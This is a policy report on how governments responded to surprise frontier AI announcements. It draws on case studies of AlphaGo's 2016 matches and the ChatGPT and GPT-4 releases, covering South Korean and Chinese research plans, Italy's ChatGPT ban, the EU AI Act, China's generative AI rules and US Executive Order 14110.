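# How governments respond to sudden frontier AI announcements

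## Surprise announcements and how to tell what governments did because of them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies build these models. A capability shock occurs when one of them announces or releases a system that can do something officials and investors did not expect so soon. Since 2016, such shocks have preceded national research programmes, product bans, international summits, new testing rules and sharp falls in share prices. Governments were going to do some of these things anyway, so the shocks did not cause all of them.

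Whether an announcement counts as a shock depends on what people expected beforehand. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that Sputnik surprised Washington in 1957 because the supposedly backward Soviet Union launched a satellite first, not because anyone there had thought satellites impossible. They say the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked Washington in 2025 for a similar reason. The paper uses the term "strategic technological surprise" only for developments that require a major response. That definition suits advice on how to prepare, but using it to study whether shocks lead to responses would be circular, because it excludes every shock that governments ignored. This report therefore defines a capability shock without reference to the response.

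### Three kinds of shock, and how a government hears of them

Some shocks are public demonstrations or products. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and millions of people formed an opinion by using it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the following two months. Programmers and mathematicians tended to join the discussion early and to like the product, while people who write for a living came later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical mainly because new people joined, and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A government that judges public opinion by the first week's reactions is therefore relying on an unrepresentative group.

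Other shocks are restricted releases with a warning, in which the developer gives a model only to selected organisations and explains why it is too risky for everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most outsiders cannot try such a model, so they rely on the developer, its chosen partners or a government's testers for information about it. In a borderline case from 30 November 2026, Anthropic gave a warning but had not yet released the model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company held the model back to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking.

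A company can also report on its internal progress, as in the November 2026 reports that AI was speeding up AI research. There may be no product to examine, and most of the evidence is in the company's records. These announcements are the hardest to check, and probably also the easiest to dismiss or read too much into.

Officials may learn of a surprise announcement from the press, which can be slow. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the peak of the broader public reaction a week later. Private briefings are faster. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes briefings for the US and UK governments around that model's announcement. But in a briefing, the company chooses what to disclose. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns of "governance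 by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to find out and leave the rest unregulated. A developer that has seen disclosure lead to a crackdown might also hesitate to report its next dangerous finding.

A government can reduce that dependence by running its own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models before the public can use them. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding mission was to "minimise surprise" from unexpected advances. But AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and a developer in a rival country may not give it.

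Intelligence agencies have, at best, a mixed record of predicting when surprises will come. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than the United States had estimated. They also describe warnings that reached officials but failed because people assumed the event could not happen, were busy with something else, or worked in agencies that did not share fragments of information. The same failures can occur outside intelligence work, so a government can receive a full briefing from an AI company and still be surprised.

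### Four kinds of response

Governments respond to capability shocks mainly in four ways. They spend public money on research, computing or training. They restrict a rival or a product, for instance by banning an app or imposing export controls, which require a government licence to transfer certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. They adopt safety measures, meaning tests, rules and reporting duties. And they seek access to the model for their own agencies.

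Many acts belong to two kinds at once:

- *Spending and safety.* The UK's institute is a publicly funded research organisation, and its work is testing.
- *Restriction and safety.* In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, during a review of its cybersecurity risks, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports. The limit kept a product from most customers, and officials justified it on safety grounds.
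- *Safety and access.* The US executive order of early June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government before release. Agencies can test a model that way, and they also get hold of it before others do.
- *Access and restriction.* The White House reportedly stalled the rollout of Mythos to more firms, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that officials cited a shortage of computing capacity as one important reason. If the worry was that new customers would leave too little capacity for government users, the act was a restriction in form and partly a bid for access in purpose. The public reporting does not settle that.

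An act that both speeds up investment and creates safeguards counts under both headings. If it were counted under only one, the labelling rather than the evidence would determine whether shocks appear to mostly speed up investment or mostly produce safeguards. A shock can also lead to both through separate acts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that one demonstration may raise security concerns and shift investment priorities at the same time.

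### Why a shock sometimes changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a push that gets a problem noticed in government. It could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses Birkland's own 1997 definition, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw.

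Capability shocks meet some parts of this definition but not others. ChatGPT's launch was sudden and public, but it was a feat, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues note that feats showcase a technology's potential while accidents highlight its risks. A restricted release points to future harm, but officials may hear of it before the public. A report on internal progress identifies no particular community at risk. Events that fit the definition poorly can still have large effects. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 also failed the definition, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, yet it profoundly affected what Congress and the press discussed.

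Policy change requires more than attention. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) sets out Kingdon's account, in which three things develop more or less separately: awareness of problems, proposals for solving them, and the political will to act. Policy changes when all three meet during a brief "policy window". Attention can jump to a new problem in a day, but a workable proposal takes far longer because officials, researchers and interest groups have to revise it until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to elected politicians. Anyone who starts drafting after the shock will usually be too late, and the people who succeed, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

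The policy a government adopts after a surprise may fit the problem only loosely. The sponsors of the American education act that followed Sputnik had wanted federal money for education long before anyone worried about Soviet satellites. The Senate had passed bills for it in three successive Congresses, but all died in the House, according to the Senate history quoted by STS Infrastructures. On the day of the launch, a committee clerk, Stewart McClure, sent the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, a memo recalling those failures. McClure suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure, and Hill and Representative Carl Elliott named it the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* quotes a colleague of Elliott's who remembered him saying "This is our chance to do something". The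 act passed less than a year after the launch.

This gives some reason to expect spending to come more easily than safety rules. More money for an existing programme needs little new design, whereas a testing regime needs specialists, agreed standards and usually legal authority. Leicht and Phillips-Robins stress that officials cannot create evaluation standards at the last minute. Some direct evidence on AI comes from a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, reviewed in Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Lawmakers' attention followed public attention to AI when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. This finding concerns attention rather than enacted policy, so it only partly supports the expectation.

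Attention then fades. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how "alarmed discovery" of a problem is followed by declining interest as people realise what the solutions would cost. Other issues also compete for the same officials' attention, and most policy windows close before anyone uses them. But measures that a government enacts in the meantime can last. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. DeLeo and colleagues caution, however, that a new law or a larger budget does not prove that a government learned anything, since many such measures only give existing institutions more money.

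Some people who want stricter AI policy are counting on a future shock to win the argument. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, objects that these hopes are often too vague to prepare for. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions such an event would have to meet, including being likely to happen, coming early enough to act on, making a strong impression and unfolding quickly. In research on disasters, DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that experience with a problem builds up over several events. If AI works the same way, what governments did after Mythos may partly be a response to earlier shocks.

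### Did the shock cause the act?

The case that a government acted because of a surprise announcement can be strong or weak, depending on the timing, the government's earlier plans, the reasons officials gave, and what comparable governments did. This evidence has to be considered together because no single test is conclusive.

Timing is the first thing to check because it can rule out a cause. AISI published its test results for Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the UK government sent business leaders an open letter about the heightened cyber risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. These short gaps are persuasive evidence that the announcement prompted both actions. However, the gap has to be measured from when officials learned of the model, because a government that was briefed privately may respond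 before the public announcement.

Earlier plans often weaken the case that an announcement caused a government's action. AISI routinely tests leading models, so it might well have tested Mythos even if nobody had been alarmed. The letter to business leaders looks more like a product of the shock. But a shock can still matter when a plan already exists. A bill to fund education existed well before Sputnik, and the satellite seems to have changed its chance of passing. It helps to ask separately whether a shock changed a policy's content, its timing or its chance of passing.

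Officials' stated reasons are useful but need discounting. After Mythos, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order under which models would have to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had walked this back by that evening. Hassett's remark is good evidence that officials were thinking about the model, but not of what the government had decided. Officials can also have an interest in citing a shock as their reason, as the sponsors of the education act did.

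Comparing governments can also help show whether an announcement caused a response. If several governments with different politics take the same step soon after the same news, the news is a likely cause. If only one does, the reason may be domestic. Nguyen describes a stricter version of this reasoning that economists use. They compare units that an event affected with a control group that it did not, and assume that both would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Famous AI announcements leave almost no control group because every government hears of them, but governments differ in their exposure, such as whether they received a briefing or have a national developer to protect.

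Simple before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of an announcement from the effects of other events in the same period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. This design can show that opinion changed over that year, but not how much of the change was due to ChatGPT.

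### Measuring what investors thought

For share prices there is a more exact method, the event study. It estimates how far news moved a share beyond what the whole market's movement would explain. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard form. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return one would have predicted without the event:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

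Here $R_{it}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the market's return that day. The number $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and $\alpha_i$ is the share's average return when the market's return is zero. Analysts estimate both from an earlier period, often the 120 trading days before the event, so that the event itself cannot distort the prediction.

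An invented chipmaker has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1.5$. On the day of an AI announcement, the market falls 2% and the chipmaker's shares fall 10%. The predicted return is 1.5 × −2% = −3%, so the abnormal return is −10% − (−3%) = −7%. If the company was worth $1 trillion, journalists will report a loss of $100 billion, but only $70 billion of it is abnormal. The next day the market rises 1% and the shares rise 2.5%. The predicted return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is +1%, which brings the two-day total to −6%. Whether that is large depends on how much the shares usually move for reasons the market doesn't explain. If those daily movements have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation over two days is about 2.8 points. A fall of 6 points is a little over twice that, so it is probably not due to chance, though some doubt remains.

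The arithmetic of an event study is easy, and most disputes are about the dates. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, insist that the event date must be the day the market first learns the news, and that the window around it should be as short as possible. This is hard to apply to AI releases because investors may need days to understand a model's implications. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which examines 29 frontier releases, lists separate dates, a week apart, for the release of DeepSeek-R1 and the market's recognition of it.

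The second problem is that other news moves prices at the same time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) also covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. In the days around its release, Nvidia fell 4.6% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. If Nvidia typically moved twice as much as the market, an assumption made only for illustration, the market's decline would account for 3 percentage points of Nvidia's fall. Investors were also reacting to company earnings, a wider repricing of chip shares and a re-escalation of the US–Iran war, and Taboga declines to attribute any of the price changes to the model. The 35.1% fall in Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer, is much harder to attribute to the market as a whole.

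The formula can also understate the effect of AI news that lowers the whole index, because subtracting the market's movement removes part of that effect. It also requires a share price. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares in July 2026, so Taboga used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges instead, and warns that thin trading may limit what can be learned from those prices.

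## AlphaGo, 2016: new research programmes in South Korea and China

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, in Seoul, the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had developed AlphaGo. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's stones.

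Computers had beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but many researchers thought a comparable win at Go was still about ten years away. A chess program looks many moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, partly by counting pieces. Neither step works well in Go, because a player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and no simple count shows who is ahead. In the early 2000s, Go programs played at an intermediate level at best. AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it used neural networks, trained on large numbers of games, to pick promising moves and estimate who was winning.

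The public learned of this ability six weeks before the match, on 27 January 2016, when DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none the previous October. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) quotes Lee as saying he had heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger" but was confident of winning "at least this time". His confidence was reasonable, since Fan held only the second of nine professional ranks and nobody outside DeepMind could see how much the program had improved since October. Lynn, writing when AlphaGo was two games up, reports that top professionals had expected an overwhelming human victory. After the second defeat, Lee called himself "nearly speechless".

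### South Korea's trillion won

The South Korean government announced on 17 March, two days after the last game, that it would invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI by 2020, according to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023). President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with teaching the country the importance of AI "before it is too late".

The money was to go through the science ministry, and part of it would support a new research institute near Seoul. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, private companies including Samsung, LG Electronics, Naver and Hyundai Motor would set up the institute, and the ministry would then pay for its core research projects. The ministry expected the institute to become the "pivot" of the country's AI research.

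Most of the trillion won was probably coming anyway. The best evidence is 이's *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of AI investment priorities written later in 2016 at the state institute that evaluates research spending. The government had already budgeted 135.2 billion won for the field in 2016. Projected forward, that budget came to 744.1 billion won for 2016 to 2020, so on this estimate only about 260 billion won, roughly a quarter of the headline figure, was new money.

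The existing budget also included little machine learning, the kind of research that had produced AlphaGo. Machine learning received 2% of the 2016 money, while brain science and brain engineering received 35%, although the experts in 이's survey ranked machine learning as the most important core AI technology. The paper recommended directing the new money towards machine learning and a few other neglected areas. If the ministry followed that advice, the match may have changed which research the state funded more than it changed the total funding.

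Several other programmes were older than the match. Two state projects, Exobrain for language and Deep View for images, were already in development when a committee under the prime minister added AI to the national technology strategy in May 2016, ETNews reported. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* (Zhang, 2016) ties the science ministry's AI funding to Park's wider "Creative Economy" agenda. A government can hardly design a five-year investment strategy in two days, so the match convincingly explains when the strategy was announced and why it received attention, but explains its contents much less well. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" was another influence that winter. JST (2022), a Japanese science agency, notes that it had been a theme of the World Economic Forum's 2016 meeting and that the AlphaGo shock quickly made the phrase popular in South Korea.

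In August 2016, the government made AI one of its national strategic projects and gave it 768 billion won. This may overlap with the trillion won announced in March, so adding the two figures could overstate the total. 이 describes ministries and companies competing fiercely for the grants, and some of them relabelled existing projects as AI. This is predictable when a government announces a large sum before deciding how to spend it.

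The research institute opened in October 2016 but doesn't seem to have played a central role. It was still operating in April 2019, when its head, Kim Jin-hyung, gave the presentation *인공지능 시대에 대응하는 소프트웨어정책연구소의 역할*. A company database entry, BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, lists it as a start-up with 14 employees that works on financial AI and virtual characters. Such databases are often out of date, so the staff number is only a rough guide.

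Some South Korean academics were also unimpressed by the wider effort. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* (2017), the economist Park Dae-keun said investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" but the country had not trained enough engineers. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor, saw "little change" in actual capability, though he was glad that officials and businesses had noticed the subject. By then, LG Electronics had opened an AI laboratory, and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, had teamed up with Hyundai.

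The political commitment outlasted Park's presidency. Parliament impeached her in December 2016 over an unrelated corruption scandal, and that month the government issued a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society". Her successor, Moon Jae-in, published a national AI strategy in 2019 that aimed to make South Korea the world's third most digitally competitive country by 2030. The next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, also aimed for third place in the world, but in AI.

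### China's plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets targets for three dates, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy.

| By | Technology | Size of the core AI industry | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
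| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security risks |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | More complete laws, norms and policies |

Eight weeks earlier, an improved version of AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in all three games of a match played between 23 and 27 May 2017. The match took place in Wuzhen, China, at a summit that Google held with Chinese sports authorities. According to Newsweek (2019), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business, popularised the idea that this defeat was China's "Sputnik moment". The South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* states that the loss was a "Sputnik-like moment" that spurred China into a state-directed effort to catch up.

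The comparison with the Soviet satellite launch of October 1957 implies that a rival's unexpected feat convinced a country it had fallen behind, and that this fear led to a national effort that would not otherwise have happened. In February 1958, the US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded military research. Congress created NASA that July and passed the National Defense Education Act soon afterwards. Commentators applied the comparison to the United States again after DeepSeek released R1.

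### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

The match against Ke Jie is unlikely to have prompted the plan, because it ended only 54 days before the State Council issued it. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* notes that experts from across the Chinese bureaucracy drafted the document. The plan's translators disagreed about whether it was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", or a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters. Either way, agencies could hardly have negotiated a text with targets for three different years in under eight weeks.

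Ke Jie's defeat was not much of a surprise either. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, and around New Year 2017 an improved version won 60 games in a row against professionals online. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* quotes Jianlun Qian, a Go teacher in Wuzhen, who had felt a sense of crisis after the Seoul match. After the Wuzhen match, he was "indifferent to the results" and was thinking about how AI could help his pupils. One teacher's account proves little about the State Council, but it fits the order of events.

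The claim is more plausible if the Sputnik moment was the match in Seoul, sixteen months before the plan. China reacted quickly to that match. On 31 March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that a Chinese team planned to challenge AlphaGo with its own program. Two months after Lee's defeat, China's economic planning agency and other ministries issued a three-year AI action plan, which appears in a February 2017 list of national strategies by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute.

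But the action plan's title began with "Internet Plus", the name of a programme for spreading digital technology through the economy. The State Council had launched that programme in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee, with AI among its priority areas. The same South Korean list shows that Japan created an AI strategy council in April 2016 and the White House published two AI reports that October. So many governments may have acted within a year because they were all reacting to AlphaGo. They could equally have been responding to several years of progress in machine learning that their advisers had all been following, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

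Chinese official texts offer little support for the claim that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment". The 2017 plan does not mention AlphaGo. It cites advances in computing and data, international competition and China's need for new sources of growth. A lecturer who addressed senior officials on AI in 2018 traced the country's AI policy to President Xi Jinping's emphasis on innovation since the Communist Party congress of 2012. The lecture appears in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. This isn't strong evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because a Chinese official would have had good reason to credit Xi rather than a Google program.

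Admirers of the Chinese response also exaggerate its speed. The United States passed the National Defense Education Act and created NASA within a year of Sputnik's launch. China's plan took longer than either, counting from AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Neuron Makers, an unsigned history of AI, nonetheless says that the American reaction to Sputnik took years and the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo took months.

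Most likely, the match in Seoul made AI more prominent among Chinese leaders and helped people already working on AI policy get a bigger plan approved sooner, much as Sputnik had helped the sponsors of the American education bill. If so, "Sputnik moment" is a fair description of the politics, but it is misleading if it suggests that Chinese officials had been ignoring AI before the match.

### No safety rules followed

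No government is known to have imposed a test, rule or reporting duty on AI developers because of AlphaGo. South Korea responded with research money, training and industrial strategy. 이's paper relayed experts' suggestion of a forum to discuss regulation, ethics and responsibility, but as part of advice on creating good conditions for research. South Korea opened an AI safety institute only in November 2024, and The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) describes that as a follow-up to an international summit in Seoul six months earlier.

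China's plan comes closest to an exception. It promised ethical norms by 2020 and a capacity to assess security risks by 2025, but these were commitments to write rules later, and the plan was mainly about catching up and then leading. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI regulation (2025) calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era". The American research strategy of October 2016 also listed the safety and security of AI systems among its seven priorities, which directed federal research but placed no obligation on any company.

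AlphaGo gave officials little reason to do more than fund research. It played a board game, harmed nobody and was not on sale, so there was no product to ban and no obvious danger to test for. Governments were alarmed that other countries might profit from the technology first, and research funding was a natural response to that concern.

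## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023: bans, summits and new rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. It had over a million users within five days, according to TIME. Its popularity surprised specialists more than its abilities did, because the underlying language model was a fairly modest advance on ones that OpenAI had been renting to software developers since 2020. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and its abilities were more surprising. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the original ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10%.

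Unlike AlphaGo, ChatGPT was a consumer product that handled personal data. Over the next year, governments banned it, wrote rules for it and held a summit about its successors.

| Date | Act | Days after ChatGPT | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Italy bans ChatGPT | 120 | 16 |
| 11 April | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 132 | 28 |
| 24 April | UK funds an AI taskforce | 145 | 41 |
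| 14 June | European Parliament backs duties for developers of general-purpose models | 196 | 92 |
| 13 July | China publishes its final rules | 225 | 121 |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | 233 | 129 |
| 30 October | US Executive Order 14110; G7 code of conduct | 334 | 230 |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | 336 | 232 |
| 8 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 | 269 |

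Italy responded fastest largely because it needed no new law. Its regulator used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had applied since 2018.

### Italy's four-week ban

On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the grounds for the order. The Garante said OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for collecting it to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

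OpenAI blocked Italian users and met the regulator by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante set nine conditions, which appear in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT;
- show the notice to users in Italy before they registered or next logged in;
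- let non-users object to the use of their data;
- let users object too, if the company claimed a "legitimate interest" in using their data;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

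The other two conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and to submit a plan for properly verifying users' ages by 31 May. DW reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI made changes that included more information about data processing and new opt-out rights.

The data leak explains the ban's timing better than the open letter published on 22 March, in which Elon Musk and many AI researchers called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Garante was also unusually willing to act, having imposed a similar order in February on Replika, a companion chatbot. Commentators quickly linked the ban to the letter, and Scudiero (2023) wrote in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that the regulator had in effect granted the signatories' request. But the ban did not stop anyone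 from training a model, and none of its stated grounds concerned a dangerous capability.

No other European regulator followed Italy, although the same law applied. Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations, and European regulators set up a joint taskforce. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Italy's was the only final enforcement decision by a European regulator about ChatGPT's launch period.

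The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly because the company had not carried out the media campaign as ordered. On 18 March 2026, a Rome court annulled the fine without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers to one lead regulator, in the country of that base. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act against it. In February 2024, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base, so the unfinished Italian case should have moved to Ireland.

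The ban still changed the product within a month, which the fine never did. It also disrupted some users' work, though researchers disagree about how much. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, using hourly data on over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in Italian developers' productivity at only 8.7%, but warns that such estimates are too low because some people evaded the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds that less experienced programmers initially produced more and better work after the ban. The 50% fall is hard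 to believe as a measure of a four-month-old chatbot's value, and some of it was probably time spent looking for a way round the block.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft regulated uses of AI according to their risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for others, such as sorting job applicants. A model that could write poems, computer code or legal letters had no obvious place in this scheme, because its developer could not know what customers would do with it.

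European officials had noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it widely known. National governments began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021 and included a section on it in their joint position of 6 December 2022. They adopted that position six days after ChatGPT's release, so they must have negotiated it earlier. OpenAI was already lobbying on the subject, arguing in a September 2022 paper for EU officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not a high-risk system in itself.

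ChatGPT's popularity seems to have changed what the EU's rules contained. The text that EU governments agreed in December 2022 left most of the detail for the Commission to decide later. The Parliament's position of June 2023 directly required developers to assess and reduce the risks of "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models trained on very large amounts of data.

In November 2023 the negotiations nearly failed over these duties. France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter regulation, and two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied for it. The boom that ChatGPT started had helped create both demand for the rules and opponents of them, such as Mistral, which was seven months old. Negotiators announced a deal on 8 December, and TIME reported that those who favoured stricter regulation had largely won.

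The law requires all developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, a policy for complying with copyright law and a summary of their training data. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission and take safety measures, as HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* summarises. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

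### China relaxes its own draft

China already had rules for AI-generated media when ChatGPT appeared. Regulators had finalised their "deep synthesis" measures, which covered deepfakes and generated text, on 25 November 2022, five days before the launch. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies built rivals. Baidu introduced its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, and Alibaba presented its own chatbot on 11 April. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI the same day.

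The final text, three months later, was much easier to comply with.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and providers of generative AI for the Chinese public | Providers of services to the Chinese public; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
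| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Users' identities | Providers must verify real names | Requirement dropped |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent it recurring | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment before launch | All public services | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |

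China's final rules kept the draft's requirement that output reflect "core socialist values". The draft had also required output to be true, which no language model can guarantee, so a strict reading would have kept every chatbot off the market. The internet regulator had written the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, joined it in issuing the final version. They added passages encouraging investment in chips, shared computing and training data. The changes suggest that officials concerned with growth gained influence between April and July, although companies' comments on the draft probably mattered too.

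### American promises and Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration began by asking companies for voluntary commitments. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic on 4 May 2023, and seven companies signed commitments on 21 July. They agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and there was no stated penalty for breaking any of the commitments.

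Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

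The gap between the American and European thresholds matters in practice. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. An invented model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. It would fall under the EU's stricter duties, but its developer would have nothing to report under the US order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so no known model had crossed the American line when Biden signed.

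The order did not let the government block a model, however bad its test results were. Experts told TIME that the president had reached the limits of his powers and that stronger rules would need a law from Congress. The order also invested in a pilot of a national resource to give academics computing power and data. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) welcomed the pilot, as the company had long supported such a resource.

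Not all of this was a response to ChatGPT. Linklaters (2023) notes that the order built on an AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. Congress had required that framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. The new part of the order was the reporting duty for the largest training runs.

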